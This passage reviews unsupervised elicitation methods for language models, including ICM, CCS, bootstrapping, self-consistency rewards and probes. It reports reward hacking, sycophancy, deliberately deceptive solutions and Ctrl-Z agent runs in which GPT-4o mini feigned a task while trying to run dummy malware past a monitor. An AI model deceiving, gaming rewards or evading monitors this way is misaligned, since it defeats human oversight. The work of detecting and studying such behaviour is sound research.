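CCS did much worse than ICM on the three tasks where Wen and colleagues compared them, even at its best layer. But the scoring rule may not explain all of the gap. CCS leaves the model unchanged, while fine-tuning on ICM's labels can change the whole model. ICM also uses rules that connect different answers to the same question, and the CCS loss doesn't.

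*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgments with four openly available base models. On Norm Bank, a dataset of crowd judgments about everyday conduct, such as whether it's polite to quit a job without notice, ICM agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time with every model. Results on a second dataset varied by question type. For Mistral-7B, accuracy on commonsense moral questions rose from 67% with direct prompting to 96% with ICM, but accuracy on questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant rose only from 49% to 60%. The reference answers in both datasets come mainly from crowd workers, so, as on Alpaca, high accuracy shows only that base models can predict people's opinions.

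Alizadeh and colleagues also tested ICM on 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, a particular human right. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for prompted base models and 9.9% for chat models. This result is less convincing because the test measures how consistently a model affirms the rights, so marking every statement true would give a perfect score. Mutual predictability also favors uniform labels unless a logical rule forbids them.

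### Training a chatbot without human labels

In their most ambitious experiment, Wen and colleagues used ICM instead of human raters to label pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second chatbot the same way with human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses for its products.

The two versions of the paper report different experiments. In the first, Wen and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, for the reward models and Claude 3.5 Haiku for the assistants. The reward model trained with ICM was 75.0% accurate on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 72.2% for the one trained with human labels. The ICM assistant won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised one, as judged by the reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But both assistants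 were weak. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had far more training, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

In the revision, Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, and the variant of ICM for large datasets. They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, each with the claim that one was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. The reward model used to train Claude 4 Opus then graded two assistants, one trained with ICM labels and one with human labels. The ICM assistant learned faster and scored about the same on average. It did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

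ICM's results were less favorable for reward models. On RewardBench, reward models trained on ICM labels did slightly better than those trained on 5,000 human labels with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average with Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of the test, one for chat and one for math, where most of the reward models were near chance and the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM beat a smaller set of 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet.

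Wen and colleagues say that ICM can only draw on abilities the model already has, so good human labels can still teach the model more on tasks such as math. They expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task. But ICM's advantage over human labels was smaller for the stronger of the two models compared. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

If the reward model behind Claude 4 Opus was trained on human ratings, as reward models usually are, a high score in the chatbot experiment means that people would probably approve of the responses. The score can't show whether ICM avoids mistakes that human raters miss.

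Because ICM still needs people, Wen and colleagues suggest combining it with constitutional AI, in which people write the principles an assistant should follow. ICM would label which of two responses follows each principle better, and people would check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

### Poems about the sun

To find ICM's limits, Wen and colleagues designed a task it should fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The reference labels always marked that poem as better, to match an imagined person who prefers poems about the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

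ICM fails here because the base model judges poems by standards that have little to do with the sun. Labels that follow the person's preference don't fit what "better" usually means, and nothing in the input hints at that preference. Any method without labels would fail for the same reason. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can elicit only concepts already salient to the model.

The test covers a simple case in which the concept people want isn't salient at all. It leaves out the harder case that Farquhar and colleagues tested, in which another feature is more prominent than the right answer. ICM could fail there too. For example, labels that follow popular opinion could be free of contradictions and easy to infer from one another, so they might score as well as the true labels or better.

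## Why coherence methods succeed when they do

ICM has several parts, any of which could account for its accuracy. It puts labelled examples in the prompt, lets the model revise its labels, forbids contradictions, and searches for labels that predict one another. Wen and colleagues believe that mutual predictability matters most. Later work found that much simpler methods do nearly as well and that even random labels help.

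### Removing parts of ICM

Wen and colleagues ran ICM without the rule against contradictions. On TruthfulQA, results got only moderately worse. On Alpaca, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which the rule is meant to prevent. Runs without the rule could often still reach the same top accuracy, but more of them collapsed in this way.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether ICM works simply because base models tolerate some wrong labels. They put ICM's labels in the prompts of Llama models and compared them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random. ICM's labels always did substantially better, and the researchers suspect this is because these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. A random error can mark an easy claim such as "2 + 2 = 5" as true, which contradicts everything else in the prompt. ICM's errors tend to fall where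 the model would have made the same mistake, so the prompt still illustrates one clear concept. This helps accuracy, but it also makes ICM poorly suited to finding the errors that remain.

On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, starting the search from random labels gave about the same average accuracy as starting from golden ones, with slightly more variation. When every starting label was wrong, accuracy dropped moderately. The search can return to early labels and change them, and what the base model learned about the meaning of "True" seems to outweigh a few bad examples.

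### Simpler methods that come close

Shrivastava and colleagues built methods that need less compute from ICM's other parts, leaving out mutual predictability. The simplest puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Four of these raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA over a prompt with no examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a percentage point of prompting with golden labels. Random labels carry no information about the right answers, so the gain must come from showing the model what the task looks like. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels levelled off at about 61%, while golden labels reached about 68%.

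Bootstrapping uses the model's answers from one round as example labels in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model each question without examples, put eight of its answers in a prompt and asked again, then put 128 of the new answers in the final prompt. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to the level reached with golden labels. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't improve much until at least the second round. Keeping only the model's most confident answers helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but made little difference after more rounds or on the other two datasets.

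The last method enforces consistency directly. If several answers to a math question conflict, it labels as true only the one the model is most confident in. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses after this correction almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA. The correction applies only to the training data, because someone checking a single answer has no others to compare it with.

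Bootstrapping took about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples, far less time than ICM needed for 256 with the same model. But the accuracy comparison isn't quite fair to ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues took its scores from Wen and colleagues, whose prompts ended in a stray space. Llama normally treats a space as part of the next word, so a final space makes it likely to continue with a number. Given "The capital of France is" and a space, it continued with "1300KM from Spain". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for prompts without examples and more for prompts with random labels.

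The author gender task also left less room for improvement than Wen and colleagues had reported. They found about 65% accuracy without examples and 80% with golden labels, while Shrivastava and colleagues found about 75% and 78% and aren't sure why their figures differ.

### Leaked answers and a failed reproduction

TruthfulQA lists several answers to each question. Wen and colleagues describe their rule as not allowing two different answers to both be true. Shrivastava and colleagues say the rule used on this dataset is stronger, because it gives two answers the same label if their reference labels match and opposite labels if they don't. A model that is sure about one answer can therefore work out the others, even if it would have got them wrong when judging them separately.

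One TruthfulQA question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Several of the listed answers are false and contradict one another. The rule allows only two ways to label them, all true or all false, and the contradictions make the all-true labels harder to predict. Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may therefore come from the reference answers, although nobody has measured how much.

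Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the author gender task, accuracy rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. ICM's developers confirmed that the settings matched their own, and other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given higher accuracy, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

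This makes the published scores a less reliable guide to what someone else would get. It doesn't show that the original results were wrong, since one of ICM's developers had repeated them with separate code.

The small training sets in these comparisons also favor methods without labels. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. Using all of them improved fine-tuning on golden labels by about 10 points. The simpler methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. So matching golden labels on fewer than 3,000 examples doesn't mean that a method has elicited everything the model could learn to do.

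### Coherence as compression

Qiu and colleagues offer a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + … = log₂ P(all the answers)

Maximizing coherence means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description, as in data compression. A good code uses about −log₂ P bits for an outcome with probability P, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. Ten yes-or-no labels take ten bits if they are unpredictable, but only about 1.5 bits if they follow a pattern and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones.

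In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest use mustard or another sauce on burgers, and ketchup or another sauce on fries, with 17.5% choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for either food, at 30% compared with 35% for each alternative. But "mayonnaise on both" is the most likely pair and takes 1.74 bits to encode, while each of the other four pairs takes 2.51. Choosing the most coherent set of answers can therefore mean rejecting the answer that looks best for each question on its own, which could correct a mistake or introduce one.

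Short descriptions also make luck less likely. Suppose someone knows the right answers to N questions, drawn at random from a larger set, and picks a set of answers to all the questions that agrees with the known ones. Many wrong sets might agree by chance. But at most 2^L sets can have a description of L bits or fewer, so a short set that fits is less likely to be a fluke. Qiu and colleagues prove that, except with probability δ, accuracy on all the questions differs from accuracy on the known ones by at most:

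√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.01, this is about 10 percentage points for a 100-bit set of answers and 32 points for a 1,000-bit set.

### What the theorem guarantees

The length of a description depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues call the prior. Their main theorem, Theorem 5.5, gives a minimum accuracy for someone who fits the known answers while penalizing long descriptions. That minimum is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers, meaning that coding those answers with the prior's probabilities wastes as few bits as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available, because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

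The theorem assumes that δ is extremely small, so that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits in a typical set of true answers. If a typical set has 100 bits, log₂(1/δ) might be 1,000. The guarantee is then almost uninformative with fewer than about 2,000 known answers, and reducing its largest penalty to 10 points takes 200,000. With 200,000 known answers, a prior that wastes 50 fewer bits raises the guaranteed accuracy by only about half a point.

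Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed minimum accuracy is not the same as high accuracy in practice, and they haven't compared coherence with other penalties experimentally. ICM also has no known labels to fit. They suggest that the pretrained model makes up for this because it has already learned from a great deal of data, so maximizing coherence alone has much the same effect as fitting labels with a penalty. They support this conjecture with an informal argument.

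The theory also predicts that the search may settle on coherent but false answers unless the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the prior. This may explain why ICM failed on poems about the sun, because labels that follow one person's unusual taste have a long description under the base model. Popular misconceptions are a harder case, because they could have a short description too. Qiu and colleagues think that most coherent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, would score badly because they contradict the training data. That argument seems less convincing for a falsehood that much of the training data repeats.

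In one of their experiments, coherence favored a shared style rather than accuracy. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and repeatedly rewrote each answer in light of the others. After many rounds, the style of the four emotional answers had spread to the other 12, and the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose the setup where this effect was clearest.

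Another experiment suggests that coherence can reveal errors that a judge misses. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard math problems, and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. When a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored the solutions one at a time, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. But the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how much more probable related solutions became when the small model was given them together. GPT-5 wrote its false solutions on request, so the result may not carry over to a model trained to evade this kind of check.

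### How debate and bootstrapping fit the theory

Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to find coherent answers. It redraws the answer to one question at a time, given the current answers to all the others. Over many rounds, it produces sets of answers in proportion to their probability, and lowering the temperature makes the most probable sets more common.

Debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question, is the case with only two "answers". Each side rewrites its argument in response to the other's, and each rewrite is a step of Gibbs sampling. This produces two arguments, each written to account for the other. The theory covers this exchange but can't be used to determine which side is right.

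In a simple form of bootstrapping, the model answers questions in sequence and sees all its earlier answers. At normal temperature, this draws each set of answers with exactly the probability the model assigns it. At low temperatures, Gibbs sampling concentrates on the most coherent sets, and bootstrapping approximates it less well.

In a test of Gibbs sampling on grade-school math, the average accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different test conditions, so much of the gain may be ability that the initial prompt had failed to elicit.

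### Rewarding majority answers

Other methods look for agreement among several answers to the same question. They use reinforcement learning, with a reward that the model's own outputs determine. In the majority-vote version, the model writes N solutions and gets this reward for each:

reward = 1 if the solution ends in the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) explains that a model's most common answer across several attempts is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so it can serve as a training signal for as long as that advantage lasts.

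He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with correct labels as the reward for training a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. At first, majority voting matched or beat correct labels on three sets of competition math problems. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable of the many settings they tried collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

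Their explanation is that the reward strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers. If a fraction p of the solutions end in the most common answer, a full update would change it to:

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The parameter β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behavior. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and other answers the rest. If e^(1/β) is 2, the wrong answer's share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84% over three updates, while the right answer's falls to 9%. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. He et al. prove that the most common answer's share goes to 100% if the same answer stays the most common throughout.

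Taking more samples doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate errors caused by an unlucky sample from errors where the model's usual answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time. By their formula, a vote among 101 samples picks the wrong answer at least 87% of the time, and a vote among 501 picks it more than 99.99% of the time. In general, nobody can tell from the votes alone that the majority is wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

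A model can also reach agreement without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model trained on science questions calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All of its attempts gave the same answer, so it got the full reward. This is equivalent to ICM labelling every claim "True", except that the majority-vote reward has no rule against it.

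Wrong votes don't always harm training. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong. In each case, the model then solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. But these were the two problems that had gone from wrong to right in an earlier experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to fix. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests looking at whole batches of questions, where the effect of wrong votes depends on whether the errors share a component that pushes training in one direction.

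### Rewarding confidence and low entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a choice between two tokens, it is 1 bit if each has a probability of 0.5, and 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Rewarding low entropy pushes a model to be more certain about each token it writes:

reward = −(average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole solution)

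*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that training models only to be more confident improved their accuracy on math and science benchmarks across several model families. Some of the largest gains came from Qwen math models that had started near zero because they followed instructions poorly, so those gains probably reflect better instruction following as well as better reasoning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabelled example matched or beat reinforcement learning with large sets of labels. One example can hardly teach a model much mathematics, and the paper attributes the gain to better use of what the model already knew.

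A third version, in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards low entropy over the groups. The entropy is 1.3 bits if eight answers fall into groups of five, two and one, and 0 if all eight mean the same thing. Like majority voting, this rewards agreement whether or not the shared answer is right.

He et al. compared five rewards on the same model. "Self-certainty" measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

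| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities far from equal | Slow decline |
| Token entropy | Low average entropy | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | High product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

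The last two kinds of failure follow from the formulas. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers the average entropy. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so a 100-token solution with a probability of 0.99 per token scores 0.37, while a 20-token solution with 0.96 per token scores 0.44.

To test whether such training corrects errors, He and colleagues used the trajectory-entropy reward to train the model separately on each of 25 math problems. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

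### Gains from random rewards

Training can raise accuracy even when the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers improved it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2, two other openly available models, improved little or got worse. The gains also largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 math competition.

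One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark in training. It could complete MATH-500 problems from their first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the Qwen model improved even when it was rewarded for wrong majority answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs that a Qwen3 model had memorized benchmark problems. He and colleagues used a smaller model from that series, so memorization could have contributed to its early gains.

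Other researchers don't think memorization explains everything. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data doesn't overlap with the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. It also says that training with random rewards and clipping, a limit on the size of each update, mainly changes the entropy of the model's outputs, which is what entropy rewards are designed to do.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. When the prompt included an instruction to solve the math problem, accuracy on other questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

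Wen and colleagues point out that most of their experiments used Llama models, which don't improve with random rewards, and that this makes contaminated benchmarks a less likely explanation for ICM's success. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that random examples in the prompt can help Llama without any further training, even though their labels are uninformative. On GSM8K, prompts with golden labels beat prompts with random ones by only about seven points. A method that finds better labels for such a prompt can gain only about those seven points, because random labels would produce the rest of the improvement over a prompt with no examples.

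## Tests under realistic conditions

CCS and ICM did well on datasets where nothing stood out more than the truth, right and wrong answers were about equally common, and every question had an answer. Someone who wants to use these methods on questions beyond human ability can't count on any of this. In early 2026, Canavan and colleagues built datasets, each lacking one of these conditions, and ran about a dozen methods on them. No method did reliably well on any of the three kinds of dataset.

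### Models, data and methods

The tests simulate someone who needs answers to hard questions but can't check them. This person has the unlabelled hard questions, a labelled set of much easier questions, and a base model. They don't know which distracting features the data contains, how many of the candidate answers are right, or whether every question has an answer.

The models were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, and they had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning. Prompting methods score a claim by how much more probability the model assigns to "True" than to "False" as the next word. Probes score it by the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair.

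| Method | Labels it uses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | none | Presents the claim with no examples |
| Random examples | none | Adds examples with random labels to the prompt |
| Bootstrapping | none | Uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next |
| Random probe | none | Reads off a random direction |
| CCS | none | Minimizes the consistency and confidence losses |
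| PCA | none | Takes the direction along which the pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy questions only | Learns from statements about which of two numbers is larger |
| Golden examples (ceiling) | golden labels | Adds correctly labelled examples to the prompt |
| Supervised probe (ceiling) | golden labels | Learns from the hard questions themselves |

The ceilings are estimates of how well prompting or a linear probe could do given the right answers. The list includes bootstrapping, which takes much less compute, in place of ICM, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

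Two choices that need reference answers made the label-free probes look better than they would in practice. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K, and they resolved the sign problem by taking whichever direction had the higher AUROC.

### Features that stand out more than the truth

The main test used problems from GSM8K, each with one right and one wrong solution. The model judged whether the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues marked one solution in each pair, chosen at random, in one of three ways. In the sycophancy version, the prompt said that a professor gave that solution's answer. (Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with someone regardless of whether they're right.) In the punctuation version, the marked solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods. In the tense version, it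 was in the past or future tense.

The sycophancy cue, a professor's opinion, had the largest effect, lowering the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the extra punctuation, and within 2 points with the changed tense. Canavan and colleagues suspect that a professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

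In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues had already misled label-free probes with random words and a character's opinions, and Laurito and colleagues had seen prompted models follow a character's bias. The professor had the same effect on both probing and prompting. This is not very surprising for a base model, since a writer who has just quoted a professor usually agrees with the professor. Cluster normalization did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA here.

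The professor is still an artificial addition, so Canavan and colleagues also used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, in which the competing feature occurs naturally. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. One prompt describes the statement as left-wing, and the other describes it as factually correct. With the first prompt, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones, as they should. With the second, almost every method's answers still matched the political labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles built from PCA components, which combine many probes into one score.

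The result was similar on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites. When the prompt claimed that a comment was sexually explicit, the scores of every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as, or better than, the explicitness labels.

Salience may not fully explain the LIAR result. A statement's political leaning is often visible from its wording, but whether the statement is correct can depend on facts that a model with 8 billion weights never learned, so no method could elicit them. This objection applies much less to Civil Comments, because sexual explicitness is also visible in the text.

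Independent evidence suggests that sycophancy is an especially hard case for consistency methods. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave openly available models one of four bad habits, then trained them further on outputs chosen by label-free consistency rules. One such rule generates three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability. To make a model sycophantic, they fine-tuned it on conversations in which a user always correctly proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. They then tested it with wrong proposals, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the answer is 6).

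Only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy. By comparison, 72% of runs reduced emergent misalignment (in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave broadly), and 63% reduced reward hacking (in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task). Africa and Mani think sycophancy persists because it is uniform. Sycophantic answers all followed the same template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. A rule that rewards agreement between answers would then strengthen sycophancy and weaken reward hacking.

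In a control experiment, training a model on its own most likely answers, with no consistency rule, reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so the rule may account for little of that reduction. The same control left sycophancy roughly unchanged, whereas several of the consistency rules raised it. But choosing answers with a separate reward model also raised sycophancy, so the increase isn't unique to training a model to agree with itself.

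Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the two Llama base models and hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions. The base-model result is the relevant one because elicitation methods mostly start from base models. The Llama base models were already sycophantic before the consistency training, so the experiment shows that such training can strengthen sycophancy, but not that it can create it.

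### Training sets that are nearly all safe or all correct

Anyone looking for rare bad behavior will have mostly harmless training examples and won't know exactly how many are harmless. CCS should do badly on such data, because centering also removes the information about truth when every claim is true.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did much worse than on balanced data when every training solution was correct, but at least as well when every one was wrong.

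Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that wrong solutions differ more from one another than correct ones do. Suppose the model's activation along the truth direction is −3 for a nonsensical solution and −1 for one with a small slip. Centering turns these into −1 and 1, so a probe can still find the direction. Correct solutions may all be about equally correct, which would leave much less variation to find.

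The more realistic test used sequences of ten shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) from Ctrl-Z, an earlier experiment on monitoring AI agents. In some runs, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, carried out an ordinary task. In others, it pretended to do the task while trying to download and run dummy malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

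Performance was already low on the balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study, attributes this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths in this dataset, so a probe that tracks length learns almost nothing about malice.

With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the easy-to-hard probe got an AUROC above 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight model. It trains only on comparisons of two numbers, so the imbalance in the shell commands can't affect its training, but it's surprising that it worked on shell commands at all. With the 8-billion-weight model it reached 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS could get from balanced data.

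Even at 0.87, a detector would be hard to use as an alarm. If the scores of safe and malicious sequences follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches 90% of the malicious sequences also flags about 38% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 sequences of which 10 are malicious, that cutoff correctly flags 9 and raises about 374 false alarms.

Canavan and colleagues' selection of data affects these figures in two directions. The original experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as a monitor that could replace suspicious commands or stop a run, and the malicious examples are all attacks that succeeded anyway. All of them had therefore got past a monitor based on the smaller of the two models under test, which may explain part of the gap between 0.67 and 0.87. The selection also left a clue unrelated to malice. The monitoring model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences,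 but none in the malicious sequences. A detector that recognized only this model's style would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79. The easy-to-hard probe's 0.87 is too high to come from that clue alone, but the clue could account for part of it.

### Questions without a right answer

Sometimes the honest answer to a question is that the model doesn't know, or that there is nothing to know. To test whether elicitation methods allow for such answers, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to GSM8K math problems with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions very high, wrong ones very low, and opinions in between.

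They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math. With G for the scores on math claims, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each set:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Suppose a method scores every right solution 3 and every wrong one −3, with equal numbers of each. Var(G) is then 9, and the measure depends on what happens to the opinions.

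| Scores of the political opinions | Var(P) | Difference between the averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Half 3, half −3 | 9 | 0 | 50% |
| All 6 | 0 | 6 | 33% |

Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But with the 70-billion-parameter model, every method without golden labels had a relative confidence below 60%. If the math and political scores have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the math scores.

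The low figures have at least two causes, only one of which is overconfidence. CCS mostly separated math from politics, as in the last row of the table. Much of this failure comes from the artificial mixture, as Canavan and colleagues acknowledge.

Bootstrapping failed in a more worrying way. It ranked the math solutions well but treated the opinions as factual claims, and after several rounds it marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Liberal and conservative opinions are easy to tell apart, so labels that follow this divide are easy to predict from one another. ICM favors mutually predictable labels, so it might well do the same, but nobody has run it on this data.

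CCS cannot mark a claim as uncertain, because its confidence loss penalizes an output of 0.5 even when that is the right answer. The supervised probe did much better because Canavan and colleagues trained it to output 0.5 for opinions, but this requires knowing which claims are opinions, and a user would not know that. Opinions are also only a stand-in for the most important case, factual questions that are too hard for the model. A model could handle opinions well and hard factual questions badly.

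### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two repairs. Ensembling combines the scores of many probes, in the hope that some track the truth even if the most salient one doesn't. They used 128 or 256 probes, either with random directions or from the leading PCA components. The sign of a label-free probe is arbitrary, so adding the scores as they are could make the probes cancel out. The consensus version takes the probes one at a time and uses each one to label the training set. It adds a probe's scores if its labels match those of the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and subtracts them otherwise.

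This is a majority vote, and the majority can be wrong. If many of the probes partly follow political leaning, so will the ensemble.

The other repair brings in the easy labelled questions. One version trains a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy ones. The CCS loss should favor features that matter in the hard data, and the easy labels should exclude those that have nothing to do with truth. Another version keeps the ensemble but weights each probe by its AUROC on the easy questions:

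weight of a probe ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on easy questions gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. But if one of 128 probes scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.5, the best probe gets only 30% of the weight, so the others together can still outweigh it.

Both repairs helped in some cases. Ensembles of PCA components avoided the political leaning in LIAR but not the toxicity in Civil Comments. Rescaling the probes to have equally spread scores, which should stop the strongest features from dominating, lowered accuracy on the math problems with the professor. On the shell commands with 99% or 100% safe training data, neither repair took any method past 0.75, although the easy-to-hard probe on its own reached 0.87 with the larger model. Adding a label-free loss to good easy labels can evidently make results worse. On the mixture of math and politics, the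 PCA ensemble weighted by easy questions ranked even the math solutions poorly.

The easy labels are only useful if the model represents truth similarly in easy and hard questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that this similarity can disappear when a question takes only a few steps of reasoning. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using labeled, simple statements about which country a city is in. These probes also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but they did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version of this task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version. A probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82, so the information was present in the model, but the probe trained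 on the easier task had learned the wrong direction.

The result also depends on the layer probed. In some early layers, the probe for simple statements mislabeled almost all negated ones. Longer claims were also harder to classify in these experiments, so sentence length could account for some of the decline. The largest model had only about nine billion parameters.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on simpler kinds of true and false statements failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds of statements together did well on each, so a direction that works for sycophancy exists, but training on the simpler statements didn't find it. Probes transferred between the simpler statements and sycophancy better in base models than in chat models, which is somewhat encouraging for methods that start from a base model.

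### Why nobody would notice the failures

Canavan and colleagues could identify all these failures because they had reference answers. Without those answers, a probe that had learned political leaning from LIAR would still score every statement, give opposite answers to the two halves of most pairs, and have a fairly low loss. A user who wanted to measure factual correctness would have no reason to suspect that the probe was measuring something else.

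Checking whether several methods agree wouldn't help much. On LIAR, nearly all the methods leaned toward the same wrong feature, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Disagreement would at least be a warning, but a user couldn't have known in advance which method to trust, because the one that differed from the rest was an ensemble of PCA components on LIAR and bootstrapping on Civil Comments.

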